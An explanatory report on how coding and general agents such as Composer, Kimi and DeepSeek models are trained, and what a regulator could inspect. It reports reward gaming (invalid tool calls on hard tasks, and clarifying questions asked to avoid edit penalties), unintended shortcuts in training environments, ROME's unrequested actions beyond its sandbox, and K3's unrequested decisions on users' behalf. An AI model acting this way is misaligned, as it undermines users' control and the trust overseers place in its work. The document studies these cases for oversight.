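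There is some evidence that agent training also improves plain reasoning. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the electronics company Xiaomi, describes large-scale RL on coding tasks in which the model acts over many turns. The model's scores rose on those tasks and on tests of mathematics and general reasoning. If the effect is common, a developer could have good reason to use agentic RL even for a product that only answers questions.

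Tool calls do not always help, however. *Beacon* (2026) examined models that reason about images and can call software to process them. Most of the models strongly favoured either using tools or not using them, whatever the problem. Errors from badly chosen calls cancelled most of the benefit from good ones. The paper's own model did better after RL that discouraged unnecessary calls. Training a model to make fewer tool calls therefore also requires environments and trajectories, and the records of that training would resemble those of any other agent training.

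### Does any major model still train without tool calls?

By the second half of 2026, a major reasoning model trained without any tool calls would have been unusual. *K2-Horizon*, released in November, describes all six of its models as designed for agentic tasks. The largest was trained on agents' trajectories in mid-training and made tool calls during RL. One family of models cannot show what every developer does, and the leading commercial firms publish too little about their training for anyone to check.

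The most likely exceptions are small models. K2-Horizon's smallest model has 0.9 billion weights and is meant for phones. The team's outline of its RL lists mathematics, coding, instruction following and science, but does not mention tool calls. Small models also struggle with long tasks. After extensive training on such tasks, the versions with 3.7 and 7 billion weights tended to get stuck repeating themselves, and the team had to add another training stage to fix this.

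In December 2025, DeepSeek released a much more powerful exception alongside V3.2, an experimental variant called DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek trained it only on reasoning data and allowed it to write longer answers. Speciale scored 30.6% on Humanity's Last Exam without tool calls, compared with 25.1% for V3.2, and beat V3.2 on every other reasoning test DeepSeek reported for both. It also reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 35 out of 42 points without tools or internet access. A harness prompted Speciale to write a proof, grade it and revise it until the model gave its own proof full marks or ran out of attempts.

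Speciale's advantage came at least partly from its longer answers, since it used about two-thirds more tokens than V3.2 on Humanity's Last Exam. Still, its results show that at the end of 2025 a developer could train a model that was among the best at mathematics without agent tasks in the RL data. But DeepSeek included those tasks in training its main model, and kept that model's answers shorter to save money and time.

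## How are coding assistants trained?

The earliest popular coding models completed a line of code as the programmer typed it. Developers then fine-tuned models to follow instructions, which produced assistants that could explain an error or draft a function on request. Agents that navigate a whole repository and solve complex problems in it came into wide use only around 2025, according to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, built a completion model called Tab before releasing its first agent model, Composer 1, in October 2025 (Willison, *Composer*, 2025). By September 2026, according to Lindh's *Introducing Projects*, Cursor's product could keep track of a project for months, hand tasks to thousands of subordinate agents and do recurring work without a prompt.

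Cursor has published an unusually full account of how it trained one of these commercial models, Composer 2, released in March 2026. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August and renamed the product Grok Build on 30 November, as Ehsan (2026) reported in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build*. Grok Build keeps Cursor's agent harness, according to Bonifacic's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

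### One score for many steps

DeepSeek's R1 wrote one answer to each question, and a program scored it. A coding agent alternates between acting and reading what comes back, so its trajectory has more parts:

task → action 1 → result 1 → action 2 → result 2 → … → action K → result K → score

Each action is text that the model writes, usually some reasoning and one or more tool calls. Each result is text from the environment, such as the contents of a file or an error message. The model produces each action with the whole history in view, so training adjusts this probability:

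P(action i | task, action 1, result 1, …, action i−1, result i−1)

In the simplest version, each attempt gets a single score at the end. The training program compares that score with those of other attempts at the same task, as GRPO does with mathematics answers. It then applies the resulting advantage, here the score minus the group's average, to everything the model wrote in that attempt.

The update leaves out the results. The probability of a whole trajectory is a product, in which each factor depends on everything before it:

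P(trajectory) = P(action 1) × P(result 1) × P(action 2) × P(result 2) × …

The model's weights determine the action factors, while the file system, compiler or search engine determines the result factors. Changing the weights can't alter how a compiler responds to a given command, so the result factors have no effect on the training program's calculation of which way to move the weights. In practice, the program marks each token 1 if the model wrote it and 0 if a tool returned it, and updates the weights using only the tokens marked 1. The results still affect training, because the model reads them before it writes its next action. In the K2 Team's search training, tools produced about 84% of a typical trajectory, so this rule would leave about 16% of the text to train on.

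Suppose a model makes four attempts to fix the calendar program that rejects 29 February, and only one passes all the tests. The average score is 0.25, so the successful attempt has an advantage of +0.75 and each failed attempt has −0.25. Everything the model wrote in the successful attempt gets +0.75: the search for "February", the edit, the test run that exposed two failures, the search for the second copy of the check, and perhaps a command to open a file for no reason. If a failed attempt began with the same sensible search, the search gets −0.25 there. As with mathematics answers, the useful steps stand out from the pointless ones only after thousands of tasks.

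Now set K to 1:

task → action 1 → result 1 → score

The only factor that depends on the weights is P(action 1 | task), the probability of one answer to one question. The result arrives after the model has finished, so it can affect only the score. This is the single-answer training that produced R1, and the update rule has not changed. Composer 2's version differs from standard GRPO in several ways. Cursor removed an adjustment for the length of each attempt because it biased the model towards certain lengths, and uses a different formula to estimate the penalty for drift. It also does not divide the advantages by their standard deviation, because Cursor found that this greatly exaggerated small differences in behaviour when every attempt in a group was equally correct.

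K is the number of rounds of contact with the outside world, and it depends little on how much the model writes. R1-Zero could write more than 65,000 tokens in a single action, while an agent may write ten words and then run a command.

Much of the code can also stay the same. The parts that calculate advantages, limit the size of each update and save checkpoints work for any K. Agent training adds a loop that pauses the model while a tool runs, markers that separate the model's text from the tool's results, computers to host the environments, and a scheduler that keeps one slow attempt from holding up the rest. A developer with all of this can still train a single-answer model by setting the maximum number of actions to 1. An inspector could therefore learn from the code only what the developer is equipped to train.

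### How Cursor made Composer 2

Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot had already trained to work as an agent. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion weights, of which about 32 billion are active for any one token.

The team compared three open models before choosing one. It tested their knowledge of programming, their ability to keep track of a file through many edits, and how well they predicted Cursor's private code. Kimi K2.5 had the best score for knowledge, 83.2%, although DeepSeek-V3.2 did better on the other two tests. Kimi K2.5 also ran efficiently on Cursor's systems. The team ignored tests of agent ability, which it had found to be a poorer guide to the finished model because RL can change that ability drastically. A regulator who tested base models for agent skills in order to stop agents early would have the same difficulty.

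**Continued pretraining** came next. The model learned to predict the next token in a large body of text that was mostly code, first in stretches of about 32,000 tokens and then, more briefly, in stretches of 256,000. A short round of supervised fine-tuning on coding tasks followed. To test whether this training was worthwhile, the team gave three copies of a smaller model different amounts of it and then put all three through identical RL. The copies that predicted code better also earned higher rewards in RL. This stage made the eventual agent better, even though predicting code is as far from acting as any part of the process and the stage's records would suit a completion model like Tab just as well.

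**Reinforcement learning** took place in a close copy of the product. The model received the same kind of prompt that a customer's editor would send, including recently used files and earlier messages. It could read and edit files, run commands, and search the code and the web. Cursor ran a duplicate of its production servers to handle these tool calls. Each attempt had its own virtual machine with a complete development environment, including a web browser. Cursor ran these machines on the same internal platform that hosts its customers' cloud agents, where one cluster can manage hundreds of thousands of them.

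The copy differed from the product in some environments, where Cursor removed a tool or checked tool calls more strictly to teach the model precision. Cursor also sent all internet traffic from the machines through a filter to limit any outside effects. Agents in training sometimes need such containment. Alibaba's report on its ROME model describes unrequested actions during RL that reached beyond the training environment.

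The tasks resembled what Cursor's customers ask for, and the model never trained on the same one twice. As the run went on, the team favoured harder tasks, judging difficulty by how many turns and how much reasoning earlier attempts had needed. The score rewarded correct code, short code and good engineering practice. The team added smaller rewards and penalties for style, communication and habits such as writing a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. It added some of these in response to unexpected behaviour, such as when the model began putting long stretches of reasoning into code comments, or when it stopped using every tool except the command line.

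*Composer 2 Technical Report* gives no average length for an attempt. An easy task may take a few tool calls, and a long one may run to hundreds. The length penalty gives an idea of how the team handled this range. It wanted quick answers to easy requests without discouraging persistence on hard ones, so it subtracted a penalty that grows ever more slowly:

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

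Here x is a weighted total of effort: tokens of reasoning, tool calls and their outputs, the final message, and the number of turns. The numbers k and q determine the curve. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, for example, the formula reduces to 2(√(1 + x) − 1). Going from 3 units of effort to 4 then adds 0.47 to the penalty, while going from 99 to 100 adds 0.10. An extra step is therefore penalized more on a task that should take three steps than on one that takes a hundred. The same formula applies to a single reply and an afternoon's work, with no threshold separating assistance from agency.

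Long attempts also exceed the amount of text the model can take in at once, so Composer 2 summarizes its work so far and continues from the summary, several times if the task is hard. The final score applies to the summaries too, so RL makes the model more likely to write summaries like those that led to success and less likely to write ones that left out something essential.

Composer 2 scored 61.3% on CursorBench, a set of tasks from Cursor's own engineers, compared with 36.0% for Kimi K2.5. These tasks are larger and vaguer than those in public tests. The median solution changes 181 lines of code, against 7 to 10 in two well-known public tests, and the median request is only 390 characters long. But Cursor built the test and trained the model in the same harness, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with the setting. The gains on public tests were smaller, with the score rising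 from 47.3% to 61.7% on Terminal-Bench. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which collects real bugs in several programming languages, it rose from 65.1% to 73.7% in Cursor's harness, but Moonshot had reported 73.0% for Kimi K2.5 in its own harness. These comparisons combine the effects of continued pretraining and RL.

Customers ask Composer to explain code or write a plan, and Cursor's team counts these requests among the model's common uses. One of the company's internal tests checks whether the model answers questions without editing anything, and another measures how well it handles interruptions from the user. Cursor therefore wants the same weights to work as both a tool and an agent. A customer who only asks questions still gets a model that Cursor trained to work unattended.

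### Training on customers

Cursor could simulate its customers' computers far more easily than the customers themselves, because it is hard to write a program that reliably imitates an engineer who asks for one thing and means another. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company instead trains on customers' real sessions.

Cursor deploys a checkpoint and collects billions of tokens from people's interactions with it. Software converts users' responses into rewards, which the training program uses to update the weights. Cursor then tests the new checkpoint, including on CursorBench, and releases it if it has not become noticeably worse at anything important. The whole cycle takes about five hours and then repeats. Cursor keeps it short so that the model learns almost entirely from its own recent behaviour. Customer feedback is noisy,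 and using data from an older checkpoint would make it harder to learn from and increase the risk of reinforcing a habit too much.

Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5, the predecessor of Composer 2, by comparing versions on live traffic:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

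These changes are modest, and Jackson and colleagues do not give the underlying rates or the number of customers. Most of Composer 1.5's ability came from other training. Cursor reports in *Introducing Composer 1.5* that it scaled up RL twentyfold from Composer 1, and that post-training used more computing power than the base model's pretraining. Real-time RL seems to be more a way to refine an agent than to create one.

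Two episodes show how such training can go wrong. In the first, Cursor had been discarding any example in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as one with the wrong format, so these examples had no effect on the weights. On tasks where Composer was likely to fail, a genuine attempt received a negative score on average, while an invalid call received no score. Training therefore favoured invalid calls on hard tasks, and Composer began to produce them. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

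In the second case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of editing code. Part of its reward depended on its edits, and bad edits lowered the reward. Asking a question avoided that risk because Composer wrote no code. Cursor wanted to keep useful questions, but the reward function never made asking worse than editing, so the proportion of responses with edits fell steeply. The team noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward.

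A regulator might have preferred the model that asked too many questions. It handed decisions back to a person, as a tool system should, although it did so because of a scoring fault and perhaps not when the person's judgement was most needed. Cursor had a commercial reason to correct this, because questions annoy customers who want an edit. The correction was a change to a reward function, and an inspector would need to know the history to recognise that change as a step away from tool behaviour and towards agency.

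### When deployment is part of the training run

Most proposed rules assume that training ends before deployment begins. Aguirre, for example, proposes that developers register some kinds of system before training and that independent auditors examine them before release. But with real-time RL, Cursor cannot produce the next checkpoint until customers have used the current one. At the fastest rate, it would release a new checkpoint about every five hours, so a model approved in the morning would be replaced by the afternoon.

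The method also changes the role of the person who approves each edit. Someone who reads Composer's suggestion and rejects it is supervising a tool system, as a tools-only rule intends, but that decision can also supply part of the score for the next round of training. If customers let the model work through several steps before they judge the outcome, their sessions have the same form as agentic RL, with a task, a series of actions and results, and a score. Supervised use then produces training data for a model that can work with less supervision. Jackson and colleagues expect this to go further as agents take on longer tasks in the background and users return only every few hours. Feedback would arrive less often, but each piece would be more informative because the user would be judging a finished job.

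However, the use of real-time RL does not by itself show that a model is an agent. Cursor first used it on Tab, which suggests code for a programmer to accept or ignore. Each suggestion is a single action followed by the user's response, so K is 1. A rule against learning from customers would have covered Tab, a harmless completion model, as well as Composer.

Oversight is still possible at this speed. Each of the 34 checkpoints is a small revision of the one before, and Cursor already runs automatic tests on every one. A regulator could add its own test to that set, or require a new audit whenever the weights or scores changed by more than a fixed amount. Either approach would replace a single inspection of the training records with continuous measurement of what the model can do.

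### From coding specialist to general agent

Composer 2.5 followed in May 2026, built on the same Kimi K2.5 base. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the model was trained on 25 times as many artificial tasks as its predecessor, and that an attempt at a task can span hundreds of thousands of tokens. In one type of task, an agent deletes a feature from a working program without breaking the rest, and the model in training has to rebuild it. The program's existing tests score the result.

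The model solved some tasks in ways the designers had not intended. In one task, it found a leftover cache file from a type checker (a program that checks code for mismatched data types) and worked out the file's format to recover the description of a deleted function. In another, it reconstructed missing code by decompiling a compiled program. Cursor caught these cases with monitoring software that was itself an agent. Both shortcuts required the model to explore its environment, an ability that also makes coding agents useful.

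Longer attempts made it even harder to tell which steps helped or hurt the result. If a model makes hundreds of valid tool calls and one call to a tool that doesn't exist, the mistake barely affects the final score. For Composer 2.5, Cursor inserted a hint at the point of the error, such as a reminder of the available tools, and let the model predict its response again. Cursor then trained the model without the hint to match its predictions with the hint, for that turn only. This is on-policy distillation in which the teacher and student have the same weights, but only the teacher sees the hint. The records of a long agent run may therefore contain many small corrections, each to a single reply.

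Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, trained its KAT-Coder-V2, also from March 2026, differently. The model's technical report describes separate fine-tuning and RL for five specialities, including software engineering, command-line work and web search, followed by on-policy distillation to combine the specialists into one model. Cursor trained Composer 2 only for its own harness, while Kuaishou tried to make its model work well in several. An inspector would find agent training in both cases, but at Kuaishou most of it would be in the specialists' records. Someone who examined only the final distillation would miss the runs in which the specialists first learned their skills.

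Composer 2.5 appears to be the latest Composer model, and Cursor still sells it. Cursor's newer models belong to the Grok family, which it trains with SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business. The first of them, Grok 4.5, came out in July 2026. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* calls it the company's first model built for more than software engineering. Its training included trillions of tokens of Cursor data recording how people work with code and how agents behave in their environments, so ordinary use of a coding product helped train a general agent. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the makers promoted the model more for coding and agent work than as a consumer chatbot.

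According to a footnote to the announcement, an earlier copy of Cursor's code had entered the training data by accident, which gave Grok 4.5 an unfair advantage on CursorBench. Cursor could not determine how large the advantage was. A developer can therefore be mistaken about what its own data contain, so training records can be wrong even when the developer declares them honestly to an inspector.

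In August the company used Grok 4.5 to write new fine-tuning examples for Grok 4.6, which was no longer intended only for programmers. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* describes trajectories in several harnesses, covering subjects such as science and office work, followed by reinforcement learning on agent tasks including web development and computer-aided design.

Grok 4.7, from September, has a larger base model and went through a longer RL run that gave more weight to problems that take many hours. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* reports that the model averages 110 steps and about 90,000 tokens per task on CursorBench 4.1, a later version of the company's test. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) reports that the developers also trained the model to work in the harness of Grok Bot, another SpaceXAI product, and that this made it better at conversation.

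## How does one trained model come to serve both chat and agent work?

Moonshot AI sells its Kimi models for conversation, office work and programming. Cursor used one of them, Kimi K2.5, as the starting point for Composer 2. Three generations, Kimi K2 (July 2025), K2.5 (January 2026) and K3 (July 2026), show how a developer trains one set of weights for all of these jobs. Kimi K2 is a different model from K2-Horizon, which comes from Abu Dhabi.

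### Kimi K2: essays and bug fixes in one stage

The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model with 1.04 trillion weights. The team wanted the model to plan and make tool calls over many steps, but ordinary text contains few examples of this, so the team created its own.

The team collected descriptions of more than 3,000 real programs that a model can call, and used language models to invent over 20,000 more in fields such as financial trading and robot control. It combined these programs with different instructions to create thousands of agents, and gave each agent tasks with a list of criteria for success. One model played the user, with a particular way of talking. Another simulated the programs, kept track of what each call had changed, and sometimes made a call fail. A third model compared each trajectory with the criteria, and the team kept only the successful ones. Simulation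 was too crude for software engineering, so for those tasks the agents ran real code in *sandboxes*, isolated computers where mistakes can't affect anything outside.

Kimi K2 learned to imitate these trajectories during supervised fine-tuning. It then went through a single stage of reinforcement learning that covered much of what people ask of an assistant. The model solved math and logic problems, followed complicated instructions, and fixed software from GitHub, with the fixes scored by tests. The system could run more than 10,000 sandboxes at once.

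The same stage included creative writing and open-ended questions, which have no checkable answers. For these, Kimi K2 ranked pairs of its own responses against written criteria. The team kept updating the model's judging with results from tasks with checkable answers, so that its rankings would improve as the model did. Training on mathematics and code therefore influenced how the model ranked its own essays. An inspector could not neatly divide this run into a chat part and an agent part, even with the full records.

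Kimi K2 was good at both agent work and chat by the standards of the time. It fixed 65.8% of the real software bugs in the SWE-bench Verified test. On 17 July 2025, after more than 3,000 votes, it ranked fifth overall and first among open models in a public contest where people vote for the better of two chat answers.

This first version answered without a long chain of thought. Moonshot then added one and combined it with tool calls. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Thinking* presents the resulting model as a "thinking agent" that can make 200 to 300 tool calls in a row while staying on task. Moonshot's reasoning model was therefore an agent from its first release, whereas DeepSeek's R1 could not run a search at first.

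### Kimi K2.5: learning to delegate

*Kimi K2.5* (2026) presents a single model for "chats and agents". To make it, Moonshot trained Kimi K2 further on about 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images, then ran new rounds of fine-tuning and RL.

The team wanted K2.5 to examine pictures by writing short programs, for example to measure an object or count the items on a shelf. Fine-tuning on text alone was enough to start this behaviour, and in early experiments, fine-tuning that included images gave much worse results. The team thinks text alone worked because pretraining had already linked text and images. RL on visual tasks then raised scores on text-only tests, for instance from 84.7% to 86.4% on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of academic knowledge. A model can evidently acquire a skill without any examples of it in its fine-tuning data, so an inspector can't use the absence of examples to rule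 out the skill.

K2.5 can also split a job among several agents that work in parallel. One copy of the model, the *orchestrator*, divides the job, starts the sub-agents and combines their results. Moonshot trained only the orchestrator and left the sub-agents' weights fixed. In the orchestrator's trajectory, a sub-agent's answer is another result, like a compiler's error message. Moonshot chose this arrangement because a correct final answer doesn't prove that every sub-agent did well, and a single score shared among them would reinforce some bad work.

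The orchestrator's reward had three parts:

reward = λ₁ × (credit for starting sub-agents) + λ₂ × (share of subtasks finished) + (quality of the final result)

The first part of the reward gave credit for starting sub-agents, because an orchestrator in training can settle into doing everything itself. That credit alone would encourage the model to start many sub-agents with nothing useful to do, so the second part rewarded finished subtasks. The team gradually lowered the weights on these two parts, λ₁ and λ₂, to zero, so that by the end only the final result counted.

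Moonshot also limited how long an attempt could take, measured in "critical steps". The count for each stage is the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent. If the orchestrator takes one step to start three sub-agents, which then take 8, 10 and 25 steps, the stage counts as 1 + 25 = 26 critical steps, although the four agents took 44 steps in total. In tests that required broad searches, the group finished up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent, and a combined measure of accuracy and completeness rose from 72.8% to 79.0%.

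Delegation makes trajectories harder to interpret. In this example, the orchestrator might take only two actions, one to assign the work and one to write up the answer. The training program updates the weights using only those two actions, not the sub-agents' 43 steps. Someone who counted the actions in the orchestrator's record would mistake a large agent job for a brief exchange.

### Kimi K3: 51 million sandboxes

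According to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, Moonshot built Kimi K3 by first using RL to train nine complete models, one for each combination of three domains (general, agentic and coding) and three levels of reasoning effort. A final model then learned from all nine. The study notes in Diogenes / Oratis's *Kimi K3* give the same account.

To control effort, Moonshot set a token limit for each problem and gave a score of −1 to responses that exceeded it. Training began with the highest limit, and the team gradually reduced it to produce the lower-effort models, which are best suited to quick replies.

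Moonshot created 51,219,741 sandboxes for K3's training and evaluation. One task can use more than one sandbox, because the system can copy a finished sandbox so that a scoring program can test the work without changing the original. The sandboxes used about 1.5 million different disk images, or starting states, which is probably a better measure of how varied K3's environments were. Moonshot had found that agents could crash simpler containers, which share the core of an operating system, so it moved to small virtual machines. In these, an agent can attach disks or even start its own virtual machines.

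A sandbox can spend about 98% of its time waiting for the model to write its next action, so the system freezes it while it waits and takes about a twentieth of a second to resume it. The system can also pause entire attempts. Once a set share of the attempts in a round have finished, it pauses the rest and resumes them in the next round, after the weights have changed. A long trajectory may therefore contain actions by several versions of the model, so an inspector could not match it to a single checkpoint.

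Moonshot AI announced K3 on the same day for the chat site Kimi.com, the office program Kimi Work, the command-line program Kimi Code, and the interface other companies use to build products (*Kimi K3*, 2026). K3 correctly answers 93.5% of GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions that each need only one reply. It also spent 48 hours without supervision designing a small computer chip, which worked in simulation. The same weights can handle a conversation or a two-day job, and the customer chooses between them by choosing a product.

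Moonshot lists "excessive proactiveness" among K3's limitations. K3 may make "unexpected decisions on the user's behalf" when it runs into a minor problem during a task or when the user's intention is unclear. Moonshot attributes this to training that emphasized long, difficult tasks. It advises developers who need K3 to stay within limits to state those limits in the model's instructions.

Moonshot does not report how often this happens, or any experiment that isolates the cause. The explanation is still plausible, because a model that practises long tasks with nobody to answer questions will often get more reward by guessing than by stopping. Cursor had the opposite problem when Composer learned to ask too many questions, and it traced this to the reward. Moonshot describes K3's fault as occurring during tasks, so it may not affect ordinary chat. But it does affect supervised work, where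 a tools-only rule relies on the person to make the decisions. Customers who want K3 to leave decisions to them have to instruct it to do so.

### How the model tells a chat from a job

A model such as K3 responds to the text it is given, with no internal switch between chat and agent work. In a harness, that text includes tool calls and their results. Training on both chat and agent text teaches the model to continue each appropriately.

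DeepSeek-V4, released in April 2026, still treats chat and agent work differently in one respect. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) explains that the model keeps all its earlier reasoning across user messages if the conversation contains tool calls. In a plain chat, it discards that reasoning at each new message to save space. The previous version, V3.2, discarded it in both cases, so an agent had to work out what it had been doing again after each user message.

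Keeping earlier reasoning helps an agent through a long job, but K3 needs it in every conversation, including ordinary chat. Moonshot AI warns that the model's output may become very unstable if a harness leaves some of it out. Its model card, *Kimi K3*, gives an example without any tool calls. A user asks for three random numbers, and the model generates five in its reasoning but gives only the first three. The user then asks for the other two, which the model can supply only if it still has that reasoning.

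DeepSeek's training system also offers simple function calls, containers and complete virtual machines through one interface, and a single cluster can run hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at once. A developer can switch from a function that looks up a fact to a whole computer without rewriting the training harness. The code would look almost the same in both cases, so an inspector would have to check which kind of environment each run used.

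### Specialists first, then one student

DeepSeek trained V3.2 in a single mixed RL stage, but when a model learns everything at once, progress in one domain can interfere with another. *Replay, Don't Resample* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative that it calls the common recipe for frontier models. The developer fine-tunes one model, makes several copies, and uses RL to train each copy in its own domain. A *student*, which starts from the same fine-tuned model, then learns from all the specialists by on-policy distillation.

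K3 and DeepSeek-V4 combine specialists by distillation. Kuaishou used the same method for its coding model, described in *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026). Microsoft and IQuest Research divided the work in different ways. The Microsoft AI Team's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a model with about a trillion weights, and IQuest Research's *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes one with 320 billion.

| Model | What the specialists learned |
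|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | General, agentic and coding work, each at three levels of effort |
| KAT-Coder-V2 | Software engineering; web coding; command-line work; web search; general tasks |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | Science and mathematics; agentic coding and tool calls; helpfulness and safety |
| IQuest-Q1 | Coding and command-line work with users; work in several harnesses; long coding and cybersecurity tasks; general agent work, including conversation and reasoning |

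Microsoft's division is the easiest to fit to a tools-only rule, because only one of the three specialists has agent work as its declared purpose. In theory, a regulator could ask Microsoft to leave that one out and combine the other two into a product that answers questions. An inspector would still have to check whether the science specialist had made tool calls during training.

Microsoft's model also has a simpler history than most. The team pretrained it without text generated by language models, did not distil it from any other company's model, and began RL without first showing it examples of written-out reasoning. Its abilities should therefore be easier to trace to Microsoft's own training runs. K2-Horizon's fine-tuning examples came mostly from two other companies' models, so part of its history is in those companies' records.

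IQuest-Q1 can't be divided this way. All four of its specialists have "agentic" in their names, and the "general agentic expert" teaches conversation and reasoning as well as web search and office tasks. A regulator who removed every agentic specialist would leave the chat product without a teacher. But the word alone is weak evidence. IQuest also uses the label "reasoning agent" for tasks that its software generates from scientific documents, each with a reference answer, and another company might call the same material a question set.

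IQuest-Q1 began learning from agents long before the specialists existed. The developers built more than a million runnable tasks from code repositories, let an agent attempt each one, and used the valid and complete trajectories in mid-training. To monitor progress in pretraining and mid-training, they measured how well the model predicted recorded trajectories it had not seen. A low prediction error meant that the model already assigned high probability to a competent agent's behaviour before taking any action itself.

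### How the student learns

Because the teacher in on-policy distillation marks the student's own attempts, the student gets corrections for the mistakes it actually makes. IQuest's version works as follows. The student receives a task and attempts it, with tool calls if the task allows them. The training program selects one teacher according to the task's domain. For each token the student wrote, the program looks up two probabilities: the one the student gave to that token, p, and the one the teacher would have given it in the same place, q. The token's mark is

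a = log(q / p), limited to the range from −c to +c

A positive mark means that the teacher considers the token more likely than the student did, and a negative mark means the reverse. The limit c keeps one surprising token from dominating the update. Training then adjusts the student's weights, θ, to minimise

L(θ) = −(1/B) × Σᵢ (mᵢ/Tᵢ) × Σₜ aᵢₜ × log p_θ(yᵢₜ | hᵢₜ)

B is the number of attempts, and yᵢₜ is the t-th token the student wrote in attempt i. The history hᵢₜ is everything before that token, including any text returned by tool calls. Tᵢ is the number of tokens the student wrote in attempt i, and mᵢ is 0 if the attempt got stuck repeating itself and 1 otherwise. Minimising L makes tokens with positive marks more probable and tokens with negative marks less probable. As in other agent training, text returned by tool calls gets no mark.

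Suppose a user asks about tomorrow's weather, and the student can begin by calling a search engine or by answering from memory. The student gives searching a probability of 0.2 and answering from memory 0.8. The teacher, trained on web searches, gives them 0.6 and 0.4. If the student searches, the mark is log(0.6/0.2), or about +1.10 with natural logarithms. If it answers from memory, the mark is log(0.4/0.8), or about −0.69. Both outcomes push the student towards searching more often. A different teacher, trained to answer from memory, could push the same student towards doing that on other questions.

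The student therefore learns its teachers' habits token by token, including when to act and when to reply. Because each token is scored separately, the student gets much more detailed guidance from a long attempt than it would from GRPO, which gives one score per attempt.

Yue and colleagues point out a difference between K3 and DeepSeek-V4. K3's student gets a mark only for the token it chose, as in IQuest's version. DeepSeek compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token, using a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

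KL = Σ p × log(p / q)

The sum covers all the tokens the model could have written. In the weather example, it is 0.2 × log(0.2/0.6) + 0.8 × log(0.8/0.4), or about 0.33. The average of the two marks, weighted by how often the student makes each choice, is the negative of that number. The two methods therefore have the same target, apart from the limit on the marks, but DeepSeek's gives a less noisy signal because it doesn't depend on which word the student picks.

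The student learns to chat if the history contains only a question, and to work as an agent if it contains forty tool calls and their results, but neither formula changes between the two cases. Because IQuest divides by Tᵢ, a short reply and a long coding session carry the same weight in the average, and a reader could not tell the proportion of each from a log of L.

### What the merging run reveals

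An inspector who could examine only the final run, in which the student learns from the specialists, would easily find signs of agent training if the run used ordinary on-policy distillation. The student makes new attempts in every domain, so the specialists' sandboxes and tools must all keep running, and the records contain full trajectories.

The inspector would learn much less about why the student behaves as it does. IQuest's objective contains no task score, only the teachers' marks. If a developer had earlier changed one specialist's reward to discourage clarifying questions, the final run would show that this teacher gives questions a low probability, but not why. The reward scripts, the failed experiments and most of the practice are in the specialists' records. Some developers keep a task score at this stage. Yue and colleagues note that Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash combined its teachers'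 marks with a reward for the outcome.

Yue and colleagues also found a way to train the student without the sandboxes. While a specialist trains, the system normally records its attempts, their scores and the probability of each token. The researchers fed these logs to the student in the order the specialists had produced them. The student learned from the logged scores and from the finished specialists' predictions at each point in the text, without making any attempts of its own or calling any tools.

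The test used a model with 4 billion weights and three specialists, for mathematics with Python, web-style search and database queries. The specialists' logs contained about 460,000 trajectories. Replaying them produced a better student than on-policy distillation did, with about a third as much computing power and about a seventh as much as training the specialists had taken. The order of the logs mattered more than their number or the scores, and shuffling them made the results worse. The tasks were short compared with K3's, with at most 16 rounds of code or 8 searches or queries, and nobody has shown that the method works equally well on a model hundreds of times larger.

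If it does, an inspector who looked for running environments or traffic to outside programs would find neither at this stage, even though the student was learning to be an agent. The evidence would be in the data, as it is in mid-training on trajectories.

Averaging the weights leaves even less to inspect. The K2 Team merged K2-Horizon's five specialists this way in a few minutes. IQuest combined the two methods by mixing weights from its specialists and its distilled student into the final model. The record of such a step is a few large files and the proportions in which the developer combined them, with no tasks, attempts or scores.

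To understand a merged model, an inspector would have to trace it back to every model that taught it or contributed weights. Aguirre's plan already requires something similar for computing power, because it counts a teacher's training towards the student's total. A similar rule for agent training could classify a student as an agent if any of its teachers had been one. That rule would classify all four models in the table as agents, even when they answer questions on a chat site.

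Such a rule would also depend on records that may not exist. Yue and colleagues report that developers normally throw away the specialists' logs when the runs end. Their method would give developers a commercial reason to keep the logs.

### What closed developers disclose

Moonshot, DeepSeek and IQuest release their weights, and Microsoft published a long account of its training. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their leading models private and reveal much less about how they made them. Their system cards mainly describe a model's abilities, risks and safeguards. The cards may mention reinforcement learning, but an inspector would need the actual task lists, scoring scripts and trajectories.

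OpenAI's announcement of o3 was more specific than many, and its brief description of the RL shows that agent training took place. It leaves out how many environments OpenAI used, how long the attempts were, and whether the chat and agent abilities came from separate specialists. Yue and colleagues call the specialist method the common recipe at the frontier, but the examples they name are open models such as K3 and DeepSeek-V4. Companies with closed models may use it too, but outsiders can't confirm this.

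Outsiders can test the closed models, but they can't tell from the scores how the models were trained. In Moonshot's comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94.1% on GPQA Diamond's single-answer questions and 88.8% on the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 92.6% and 88.0%. Like K3, these models are evidently good at both kinds of work, but a developer could reach such scores with one mixed RL run, merged specialists, or a great deal of imitation.

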